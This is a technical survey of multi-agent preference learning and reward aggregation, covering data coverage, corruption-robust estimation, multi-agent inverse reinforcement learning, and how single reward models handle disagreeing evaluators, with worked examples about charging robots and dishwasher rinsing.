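In the charger example, whatever the learner does with the data, its policy has robot 1 arrive early with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. If early arrival wins, robot 1 loses 0.5 each time it is late, so it could gain 0.5(1 − p) by always arriving early. Robot 2 could likewise gain 0.5(1 − q), so the gap is 0.5(2 − p − q). If late arrival wins, the gap is 0.5(p + q). The two gaps add up to 1 for every p and q, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A learner that hedges with p = q = 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 in both cases.

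### Covering every single-player deviation

How much more data does the learner need? Zhang and colleagues define the uncertainty U(π) of a joint policy as the learner's expected uncertainty about rewards, and about what happens next, in the situations that π leads to. It is small when the dataset contains many trajectories like those that π produces. For an equilibrium π*, they distinguish three conditions:

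- Single-policy coverage means that U(π*) is small.
- Unilateral coverage means that U stays small when any one player switches to any other policy and the rest keep to π*.
- Uniform coverage means that U is small for every joint policy.

With one agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy, which is called single-policy coverage. For example, a robot with data on the best way to load a dishwasher loses nothing by treating every unrecorded way as bad. In a game, the same assumption can lead to errors, because a player may do better by switching to an unrecorded option.

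Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough. For each player in every candidate policy, their algorithm takes the highest plausible value of the player's best alternative, given the data, and subtracts the lowest plausible value of the player's current policy. The sum of these differences is an estimated gap that, with high probability, is at least as large as the true one. Under unilateral coverage, both values can be estimated accurately for the equilibrium, so its estimated gap is small. The algorithm returns the candidate with the smallest estimated gap. This gap is no larger than the equilibrium's, so the candidate's true gap must be small too.

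In the charger example, the owners only have to compare some evenings on which one robot deviated. If early arrival wins, the owner of robot 1 prefers "both early" to "only my robot late" 62% of the time, because the rewards are 0.5 and 0. If late arrival wins, this falls to 38%. Enough comparisons will distinguish the two cases.

Unilateral coverage can require data on far fewer joint outcomes than uniform coverage. If ten players each choose once between two actions, there are 1,024 joint outcomes, but an equilibrium in which nobody randomises has only ten single-player deviations. But developers do not know the equilibrium when they collect the data, so they do not know which deviations to record. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and that each player's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to that player's own return. An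 algorithm that examines every joint policy is too slow for all but tiny games.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used the simpler two-phase method in their experiments, in which agents train on a learned reward, and added a penalty for actions that were rare in the data. They built four datasets of equal size from the play of expert agents, partly trained novices, agents acting at random, and teams of experts with one novice, which supplied the single-player deviations. The table gives average returns in three simulated tasks, where higher is better.

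| Trajectories in the dataset | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter each: experts, experts with one novice, novices, random | 238.9 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
| Half experts, a quarter experts with one novice, a quarter random | 221.8 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Three quarters experts, a quarter random | 35.3 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Experts only | 3.4 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

In Overcooked, a cooking game, replacing a third of the expert trajectories with single-player deviations raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8. The lower figure varied by about 55 between runs, but the difference is still large. In Reference, where two agents have to guide each other to landmarks, the deviations made no difference, and adding random play was enough. In Spread, where agents divide landmarks among themselves, all four datasets worked equally well. In a fourth task, a chase, Zhang and colleagues found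 that the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

These results are only loosely connected to the theorem. A reward model trained only on expert behaviour has no bad behaviour to compare with good, which would hamper a single agent as well. The results also depended on the penalty for rare actions, without which the return in Overcooked was 0 even with the most varied dataset. Most importantly, the training maximised the sum of the agents' predicted rewards, and the one task with opponents, the chase, used a prey whose policy was fixed in advance. Simulated evaluators supplied all the comparisons, and the researchers reported returns instead of Nash gaps. The experiments support using varied data, but the case for unilateral coverage when objectives conflict rests on the proof.

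### When some of the comparisons are wrong

The guarantee assumes that every comparison is drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change a fraction ε of the records in any way, including the trajectories. This setting also covers honest mistakes, as long as they affect only a small share of the records.

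Their algorithms first estimate each player's reward function with a version of maximum likelihood that trims the worst-fitting records. They then compute cautious estimates of each policy's value and pick the policy with the smallest estimated gap, much as before. With unilateral coverage, the algorithm adds a step because several reward functions may fit the trimmed data about equally well. It searches among them for one that makes the gap large and chooses a policy that does well even under that one.

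The damage the attacker can do depends on coverage. The part of the bound that comes from corruption grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share, ε, with uniform coverage, but with the square root of ε with unilateral coverage. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% therefore reduces this part of the bound by a factor of almost 100 under uniform coverage, but only 10 under unilateral coverage.

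The charger example suggests why thin coverage is dangerous. If only 1% of the records show one robot arriving late, an attacker who controls 1% of the records can rewrite every one that shows that robot arriving late. The bound allows for this by growing as coverage gets thinner. Nika and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can do better than the square root.

They also address the computing time. Their fastest algorithm computes a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that decides each evening which robot may use the charger alone. No player could gain by deciding, before the signal arrives, to ignore it and follow a policy of its own. This requirement is weaker than that of a Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm can meet it approximately in quasi-polynomial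 time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The bound still grows with the square root of ε.

Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, and the constants in their bounds can be very large. In the full theorem for uniform coverage, the corruption term contains a factor of exp(H), where H is the number of steps in the game. For ten steps this is about 22,000, so the guarantee has little practical value in long games unless corruption is extremely rare. The results also do not protect against a mistake that everyone makes. If all evaluators ignore the last few seconds of each clip, nearly every record is affected, and removing outliers will not help.

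### Inferring rewards from how people play

Often nobody has collected comparisons, but there are records of what people did, such as bids in an auction or the movements of cars on a road. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning estimates every player's reward function from such records. Whether an action is good for a player depends on what the other players do, so the learner assumes that the observed play is some kind of equilibrium and looks for rewards that would make it one.

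Papers have assumed different equilibria. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) assumes a correlated equilibrium. The players again share a signal, and none gains by disobeying it, even after seeing their own instruction. Drivers obeying a traffic light are the usual example. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) assumes that each player responds to the others with Boltzmann-like noise. Its method trains networks to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's own play and derives rewards from those networks. It then trains the learner's policies on these rewards until their play is hard to tell from the demonstrations.

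A method of this kind returns one reward function per player, but many others may fit equally well. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the whole set of rewards that fit. Its main example has two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

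Suppose a learner sees the hunters go for stag every time. If this is a Nash equilibrium, the learner can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. It doesn't learn what either hunter gets when the other hunts hare. The data fit a game in which stag is always the better choice, but also one with extra equilibria in which one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. If the stags then disappear from the forest, the learner cannot predict what the hunters will do or which outcome they would like. As in the charger example, the data leave out the alternatives to equilibrium play.

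### How noisy play helps

Players who make mistakes reveal more. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player is Boltzmann-rational and correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action, mistakes included. In a game with a single move, player 1 chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(β × average payoff of a against the other player's actual play)

Every action now has some chance of appearing in the data, and its frequency depends on its payoff. Freihaut and Ramponi give the first hunter a β of 0.5 and the second a β of 1. At the equilibrium they consider, the first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and y what a hunter gains by choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. A learner who knows both values of β can take logarithms and obtain two equations:

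0.89x − 0.11y = log(0.78/0.22)/0.5 = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89/0.11)/1 = 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true differences. It requires assuming that both hunters have the same payoffs, since otherwise the two equations would contain four unknowns.

This result still leaves out any part of a hunter's payoff that depends only on what the other hunter does. Suppose each hunter gets an extra 10 whenever the other hunts hare, perhaps because stag hunting frightens the neighbour's sheep. Neither hunter's own choice affects their bonus, so x, y and the play stay the same. But each hunter now gets 11 when both hunt hare, and still gets 3 when both hunt stag. A mediator who relied on observed play could not tell which outcome to encourage.

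This bonus depends on what the other player does, unlike a constant added to every reward, and it changes which joint outcome is best for everyone. Comparisons can reveal whether a hunter's reward includes the bonus. If a hunter chooses between "we both hunt stag" and "we both hunt hare", the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they pick stag 88% of the time without the bonus and almost never with it. A person can compare outcomes that differ in what other people did, but their own actions do not reveal how much they care about those differences.

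Larger games leave even more undetermined. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff table describes both players. If each has ten actions, the table has 100 entries, but the frequencies of play provide only 18 equations. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that the payoffs are weighted sums of a few known features, so that the learner has to find only the weights. The weights are unique if there are at least as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise the method returns the whole set of rewards that fit, because picking one would wrongly imply that the data identify it.

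Freihaut and Ramponi consider another restriction, in which a player's reward is the sum of two amounts, one that depends on their own action and one that depends on the opponent's. In a zero-sum game of this kind, the play determines the rewards up to an additive constant. The charger game has this form, because arriving at the right time adds 0.5 whatever the other robot does. In the stag hunt, the value of hunting stag depends on having a partner, so the restriction excludes it, along with many other situations in which people need to coordinate.

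### An equilibrium is a human model

A learner that treats observed play as an equilibrium is making assumptions about how people behave. A Nash equilibrium requires that people always choose a best option and predict one another correctly. A quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes in choosing but still requires correct predictions. Either set of assumptions can be wrong, and the learner will then attribute the difference between assumed and actual behavior to the players' rewards.

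A learner can assume the wrong amount of noise in the players' choices. As with a single evaluator, the choices alone cannot distinguish careful play for low stakes from careless play for high stakes. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, simulated zero-sum games with ten actions per player, payoffs built from five features, and a noise level, 1/β, of 2. The true weights on those features formed a vector of length 1, and the learner estimated them from 10,000 observed plays. Its average error was 0.14 when it knew the noise level, 0.50 when it assumed a level of 1, and 1.04 when it assumed a level of 4.

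Halving or doubling every weight would produce almost exactly these errors. The learner still identified which features mattered more, but got the scale of the weights wrong. The wrong scale does not harm predictions of how the same people will play the same game, but it distorts any sum of several people's rewards.

Virk and colleagues propose a method that estimates the noise along with the weights, and its error was only 0.12. But the method needs to know the length of the weight vector in advance, so it assumes how much people care instead of how carefully they choose. The simulation supplied the correct length. The method also assumes that both players are equally noisy. If one player is more careful than the other, some of the equations have the wrong size relative to the rest, and the error is no longer only a matter of scale.

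Wrong beliefs about other people can distort the learned rewards much more. Suppose a driver wants to merge ahead of another car. Going first has a reward of g for the time saved, a near-collision has a reward of −10, and waiting has a reward of 0. The driver waits, although the other driver would have made room 95% of the time. A learner that assumes the first driver knew this probability infers that 0.95g − 0.05 × 10 < 0, so g is below 0.53. But if the first driver believed that the other car would never make room, they would wait whatever the value of g, and the learner would have mistaken a pessimistic belief for a lack of interest in saving time.

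Models of limited-depth reasoning describe beliefs of this kind. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the others. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and responds to that, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. If level-0 drivers keep going, then level-1 drivers wait for them, and level-2 drivers go first because they expect the others to wait. Unlike in an equilibrium, the players' expectations can be wrong, as when two level-2 drivers meet and each expects the other to wait. The quantal version of the model adds Boltzmann noise at each level.

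*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) builds this model into IRL. The method estimates each person's level in each demonstration together with the reward functions. It starts by treating all levels as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every action. For example, suppose there are only two levels, and a level-1 driver brakes with probability 0.8 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.2. Seeing the driver brake once then raises the probability of level 1 from 50% to 80%. The method then adjusts the rewards to make the demonstrations more probable, recalculates the levels under the new rewards, and repeats.

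Tian and colleagues tested the method on simulated players and then on recordings of real drivers. On the recordings, its reward functions explained the driving better than those of an approach that labels one driver the leader and the other the follower in advance. This supports the model as a description of driving, but it is weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. A model that can vary both the rewards and the levels also has more ways to fit the same behaviour, and a cautious driver may still look like one who is in no hurry.

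### Testing the assumption on human players

Researchers need a game whose payoffs they set themselves to check inferred rewards against true ones. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) used data from Selten and Chmura (2008). Groups of four row players and four column players played 200 rounds in changing pairs, with two actions available to each player. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from the other payoffs and how often players chose each action, and compared the estimate with the true value.

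In one game, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Down gives the row player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up gives the row player 0 against Right and a hidden amount x against Left. In one session, the column players chose Left 68% of the time and the row players chose Up 11% of the time.

In this game's Nash equilibrium both players randomise. A row player who randomises must be indifferent between Up and Down, so

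0.68x = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10

and x = 13.7. The true value was 10. The calculation ignores the fact that row players chose Down 89% of the time, since an indifferent player might choose either action with any frequency. A model with noise uses that fact as evidence that Down paid more. With a β of 1.05, the quantal response equation gives x = 10.8.

Nisan and Noti's own method uses regret instead of assuming an equilibrium. Regret is the difference between what a player earned on average and what they would have earned by always playing the best single action. The method calculates the regret the row players would have had for every possible value of x. It then averages the possible values of x, weighting each by exp(−3 × regret). In this session the regret is lowest near x = 13.7, but it rises slowly below that point and steeply above it. At x = 10, the regret is 0.33 per round and the weight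 is 0.37. At x = 16, the regret is 1.47 and the weight is 0.01. The weighted average is therefore lower than 13.7, at 10.2.

The difference between 13.7 and 10.2 could affect a decision. Suppose someone considers offering this player 12 in exchange for the outcome worth x. The Nash estimate implies that the player would refuse, but the player would actually be better off accepting.

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) extended the comparison to six models of the players, using all 12 games and 108 sessions. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

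| Model of the players | What it assumes about them | Typical error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | They respond perfectly to how the others play | 3.41 | 69% |
| Quantal response | They respond with Boltzmann noise and predict the others correctly | 2.82 | 83% |
| Impulse balance | They drift towards whichever action would have paid more, and count losses double | 2.81 | 82% |
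| Payoff sampling | They recall six results of each action and pick the action with the higher total | 2.59 | 85% |
| Action sampling | They recall 12 of the others' moves and respond perfectly to those | 2.39 | 85% |
| Quantal regret | They are more likely to play in ways that leave them less regret | 2.32 | 81% |

All five alternatives beat the Nash assumption by statistically significant margins, but their order is less certain. Quantal regret had the smallest typical error because it rarely missed by much, though its lead was significant only over impulse balance. Four of the models came within 3 of the truth more often than quantal regret did.

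The comparison somewhat favors the quantal response and sampling models, because Noti took their settings, such as the β of 1.05 and the sample of 12 moves, from earlier work that had fitted them to these same games with the payoffs known. A learner in the field would not have settings fitted this way. Noti chose quantal regret's one setting by a rule of thumb, and learning it from the other 11 games instead did not change the result. Noti did not include a limited-depth model, so the comparison does not test whether level-k reasoning would recover these payoffs better than noise alone.

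The Nash assumption also did poorly in a more realistic setting. Nisan and Noti had 120 people bid for advertising slots in 24 sessions of 1,500 auctions each, and tried to infer how much a click was worth to each bidder. Half of the sessions used an auction rule called VCG, under which a rational bidder does best by bidding the true value. Even in those sessions, the equilibrium method had a typical error of 6.46, compared with 4.22 for quantal regret. Under the more common GSP rule, which lacks this property, two equilibrium methods had errors of 9.73 and 9.87, compared with 5.09 for quantal regret.

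In all these tests the learner knew the rules and had to infer only one of the eight payoffs in the two-action games, or one number per bidder in the auctions. A system that had to infer a whole table of payoffs from play would make similar errors about how people choose. It would also face the ambiguity of the stag hunt, which remains even when the model of the players is exactly right.

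## What does one reward model learn when people disagree?

When developers fit one reward model to pooled comparisons from many evaluators, they assume that every answer came from one person whose choices include some random error. This human model is misspecified whenever evaluators want different things (preference heterogeneity). In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a reward function for a "mythical" user. A policy that does well by this reward function can still serve real users badly, even on average.

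### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a company sells dishwasher robots and asks its customers to compare clips in which the robot rinses the plates first with clips in which it does not. 60% of customers value rinsing over not rinsing by 2. The other 40% pay a lot for water and value not rinsing over rinsing by 4. The average value of rinsing, relative to not rinsing, is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

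so customers would be better off on average if no robot rinsed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the first group picks rinsing 88.1% of the time and the second group picks it 1.8% of the time. The share of comparisons that rinsing wins is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

A reward model fitted to this record scores rinsing 0.14 above not rinsing, and a policy trained to maximise that score rinses for everyone. The error arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When a preference doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of picking the favourite rises only from 88% to 98%, so the second group's stronger preference barely affects the data.

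More comparisons would not help. Another company might have customers who all value rinsing at 0.14. Rinsing would win 53.6% of comparisons there too, so the two companies would have the same anonymous records, even though the policy that is best on average differs between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no algorithm can always rank options by their average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The proof assumes that people always pick the option they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to noisy choices, including Bradley–Terry ones.

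### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model's scores rank options by Borda count rather than by average value. Borda count is a voting rule that here ranks each option by the share of comparisons it wins against randomly chosen alternatives. The result is exact if data are unlimited, every pair is equally common, and the model can give each option any score. Real reward models only approximate it.

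Maximum likelihood adjusts each option's score until the model predicts as many wins for that option as the data contain. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so the option with more wins overall gets the higher score.

With three or more options, this can favour an option that few people value highly. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones only 1. But medium has the highest Borda count, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either rival, while long and short each win half of their comparisons with each other.

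An option's Borda count also depends on which other options it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give another example, in which the answer that the reward model scores highest changes when a third answer goes from 2% to 4% of the sampled answers, although nobody's preferences have changed. They looked for the same effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using estimates of how much different groups valued each answer. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. The mix would not affect the ranking if all evaluators had the same preferences and followed the Bradley–Terry model.

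Disagreement does not always do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda and average rankings agree if people's deviations from the average value are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on its shape. This fails when one option matters enormously to a few people. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave out information that poorer students badly need. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives such people less weight.

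Their proposal, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A version of the new method that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method has to assume how values vary to estimate the range, so the impossibility result still applies. Scoring by the bottom of the range also comes close to giving a veto to whichever group or standard rates an answer lowest.

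### How much average value can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. They scale each person's values from 0 to 1. With a reliability β of 4, the first group of robot owners values rinsing at 0.5 and not rinsing at 0, and the second group values not rinsing at 1 and rinsing at 0. Never rinsing has an average value of 0.4 and always rinsing has an average value of 0.3, a ratio of 1.33.

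Other populations fare worse. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This bound is about 2.1 for β = 4 and 5 for β = 10. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice the bound. RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β when the policy also has to stay close to a starting model, as is usual when training language models.

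Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound in both settings. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons between their answers, which is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. But in the dishwasher example it also rinses for everyone, because rinsing wins 53.6% of comparisons. It guarantees a limit on the worst-case loss but does not recover the average.

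### Learning more about each evaluator

The impossibility applies to anonymous data, so one remedy is to record who gave each answer. Even two answers per person help. If two randomly chosen customers each compare the clips once, both pick rinsing 29% of the time. If one customer compares them twice, both answers favour rinsing 47% of the time, because a person who picked rinsing once probably belongs to the group that likes it. The difference between these figures measures how much people disagree.

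Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to correct DPO. Their formula for the share of people who prefer one answer is

σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

where m is the average gap in value, V is the estimated variance of that gap across people, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ is its second derivative. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In the dishwasher example, m is −0.4 and ordinary DPO would expect rinsing to win 40% of comparisons. The correction raises this to 47%, which is closer to the true 54%. Doubling the correction would give 55%. Shirali and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a stronger correction than their theory suggests worked better.

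A method is consistent if it finds the right policy given enough data. Shirali and colleagues make learning consistent for the average reward by having one representative of every type of user judge each pair of answers, and training only on the pairs where they all agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are exp(sum of everyone's gaps). Suppose three customers from the first group and two from the second vote on rinsing. Their gaps add up to 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2, so 88% of unanimous votes are against rinsing, which is the right answer, but the five agree only about once in 540 votes.

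Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any consistent method that trains the policy directly on votes, as DPO does, has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but then they have to train and store several models.

The researchers tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model, on chatbot answers that they had relabelled for three simulated types of people, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For policies trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. To get the training data, the researchers simulated repeated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. Collecting votes this way from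 real people would be expensive.

Response times are a kind of information that is easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person decides once noisy evidence builds up to a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the two options differ more in value. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the dishwasher example, customers who pick not rinsing would decide in about 30% less time than those who pick rinsing, because most of the first group have a strong preference. At the other company, where everyone prefers rinsing by 0.14, both choices would take equally long.

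Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, chosen so that the weighted average equals the population's average difference in value. They prove that this works even with one answer per person. They tested it on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the angle between the estimate and the average preference was at most 4 degrees, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for an estimate from choices alone. Both estimates are close, so the practical gain was small. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, and people judging a long chatbot answer would spend much of their time reading rather than deciding.

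### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep the data anonymous and change the loss function. They first show that if the features that distinguish the answers are normally distributed, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with less predictable choices count for more. For the rinsing comparison, this variance is 0.105 for a customer with the mild preference and 0.018 for one with the strong preference, a ratio of about six to one.

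The sign estimator counts only whether the model predicts the winner of each comparison, not how confident it is. The fitted scores therefore put the majority's choice first in as many pairs as possible, but they don't have to match the size of the majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the average ranking if preferences are symmetric, meaning that deviations of any given size are equally common above and below the average. The majority then always prefers the option that is better on average.

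Robot owners' preferences are not symmetric around the average gap of −0.4. 60% of owners are 2.4 above it and 40% are 3.6 below, so the sign estimator chooses rinsing, as the standard fit does. The sign estimator removes the distortion from fitting one set of scores to many different comparisons, but it cannot detect a minority with unusually strong preferences. Its error also shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

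Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The angle between the learned and true average preferences was 63 degrees with the standard fit and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly was about 12% and 8%, respectively. The simulated preferences were not designed to be symmetric, so the method tolerates at least some asymmetry. But two simulated people's probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more.

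The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit and several methods that model separate groups. This is useful evidence, but nobody knows the true average value in such data, and accurately predicting which option most people prefer does not show how strongly the others disagree.

### Finding types of evaluator

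Another approach infers which types of people are in the data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, alternate between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type. If a person's answers each have probability 0.8 under type 1 and 0.4 under type 2, and the types are equally common, three answers raise the probability that the person is type 1 from 50% to 89%. The second step trains one policy per type with DPO, weighting each person's answers by the probability that the person belongs to that type.

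If each person makes only one two-way choice, no amount of data can identify the different types of people. Suppose half the population values three options at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half values them at −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If people instead pick their favourite of all three, the two extreme options get 44% each and the middle one gets 12%, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options per person is enough in general, if people's values are weighted sums of known features and the options vary widely.

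The practical gain was smaller in their experiment with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Policies trained on three-way choices predicted 58% of choices correctly for each of the two opposites. The figures were 52% and 55% for policies trained on two-way choices, and 53% and 51% for ordinary DPO. Policies trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, ordinary DPO was slightly better than either version of the new method.

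If a new user's group is unknown, the system needs a single policy for all groups. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is what it loses compared with the policy trained for it alone. If the robot rinses with probability p, the first group's regret is 2(1 − p) and the second group's is 4p. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/3, where both are 1.33. Always rinsing would give the second group a regret of 4.

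They tested this on simulated users based on opinion surveys in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73 with their method, 3.18 with ordinary DPO and 3.54 with an even mixture of the type-specific policies. On the personality data, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are for the groups the algorithm inferred, so they do not show whether a group it missed would be protected.

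### Personal models and overlapping groups

A system that knows its users can give different people different answers, but learning each person's preferences from scratch takes too much data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons needed per person grows with the number of parameters in that person's reward function. In the test of the sign estimator, each simulated person had 2,880 comparisons. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the data needed from each person by building personal reward models that draw on what users have in common. For example, a learner could fit three shared reward functions to everyone's data and describe each person by how much weight they put on each function. It would then need to estimate only three numbers for a new user, but the model would be a poor fit for anyone whose tastes are not a mixture of the three functions.

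Developers may instead know which groups a user belongs to. They can train a separate policy for each group if the groups do not overlap, but a retired customer with expensive water belongs to two groups and needs one policy for their robot. Training a policy for every combination of ten groups could require up to 1,024 policies, each with little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that takes all of a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, no fixed policy beats it by an appreciable margin in comparisons averaged over any of the groups. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds for each group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the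 smallest group.

The distortion of a group approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy can choose. Groups are therefore useful when their members want the same thing, and grouping customers by the price they pay for water would be far more useful here than grouping them by age. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used ratings held back from training to measure average satisfaction. The distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

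### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a policy to choose each option with a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, RLHF without a penalty always gives the first, while a proportional policy would give it about half the time.

Two-way comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an option first, though they do not give the exact share. An option's first-choice supporters pick it over every rival, so their share cannot exceed the option's vote share in its worst match-up. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to this limit. Suppose 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. The limits are 40% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C. Dividing each by their total, 125%,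 gives probabilities of 32%, 48% and 20%, so every option gets at least 80% of its true first-choice share.

The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on two-way comparisons can always give every option more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of options. Their method often does better. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, it gave every film at least 49% of its share, whereas RLHF and Nash learning gave some films nothing. But its picks were less popular, beating a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF's picks. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to balance proportionality against popularity. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

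The benefit was less consistent when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The fraction of its share that the worst-off group received rose from 38% with DPO to 50% when answers differed in style, but only from 13% to 14% when they differed in the expertise they assumed. The language model GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and sorted the answers into groups, which may have blurred the differences.

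### What should the system aim for?

The dishwasher example shows how much the goals of these methods can differ. In the table, a customer's gain is relative to the option they like less, and their loss is relative to the option they like more. The last four rows assume that the system knows everyone's true preferences.

| Method or aim | How often the robot rinses | Average gain | Largest loss in either group |
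|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, Nash learning or the sign estimator | Always | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Highest average value | Never | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 33% of evenings | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Proportional to first choices | 60% of evenings | 1.36 | 2.40 |
| Personalised | When the owner wants it | 2.80 | 0 |

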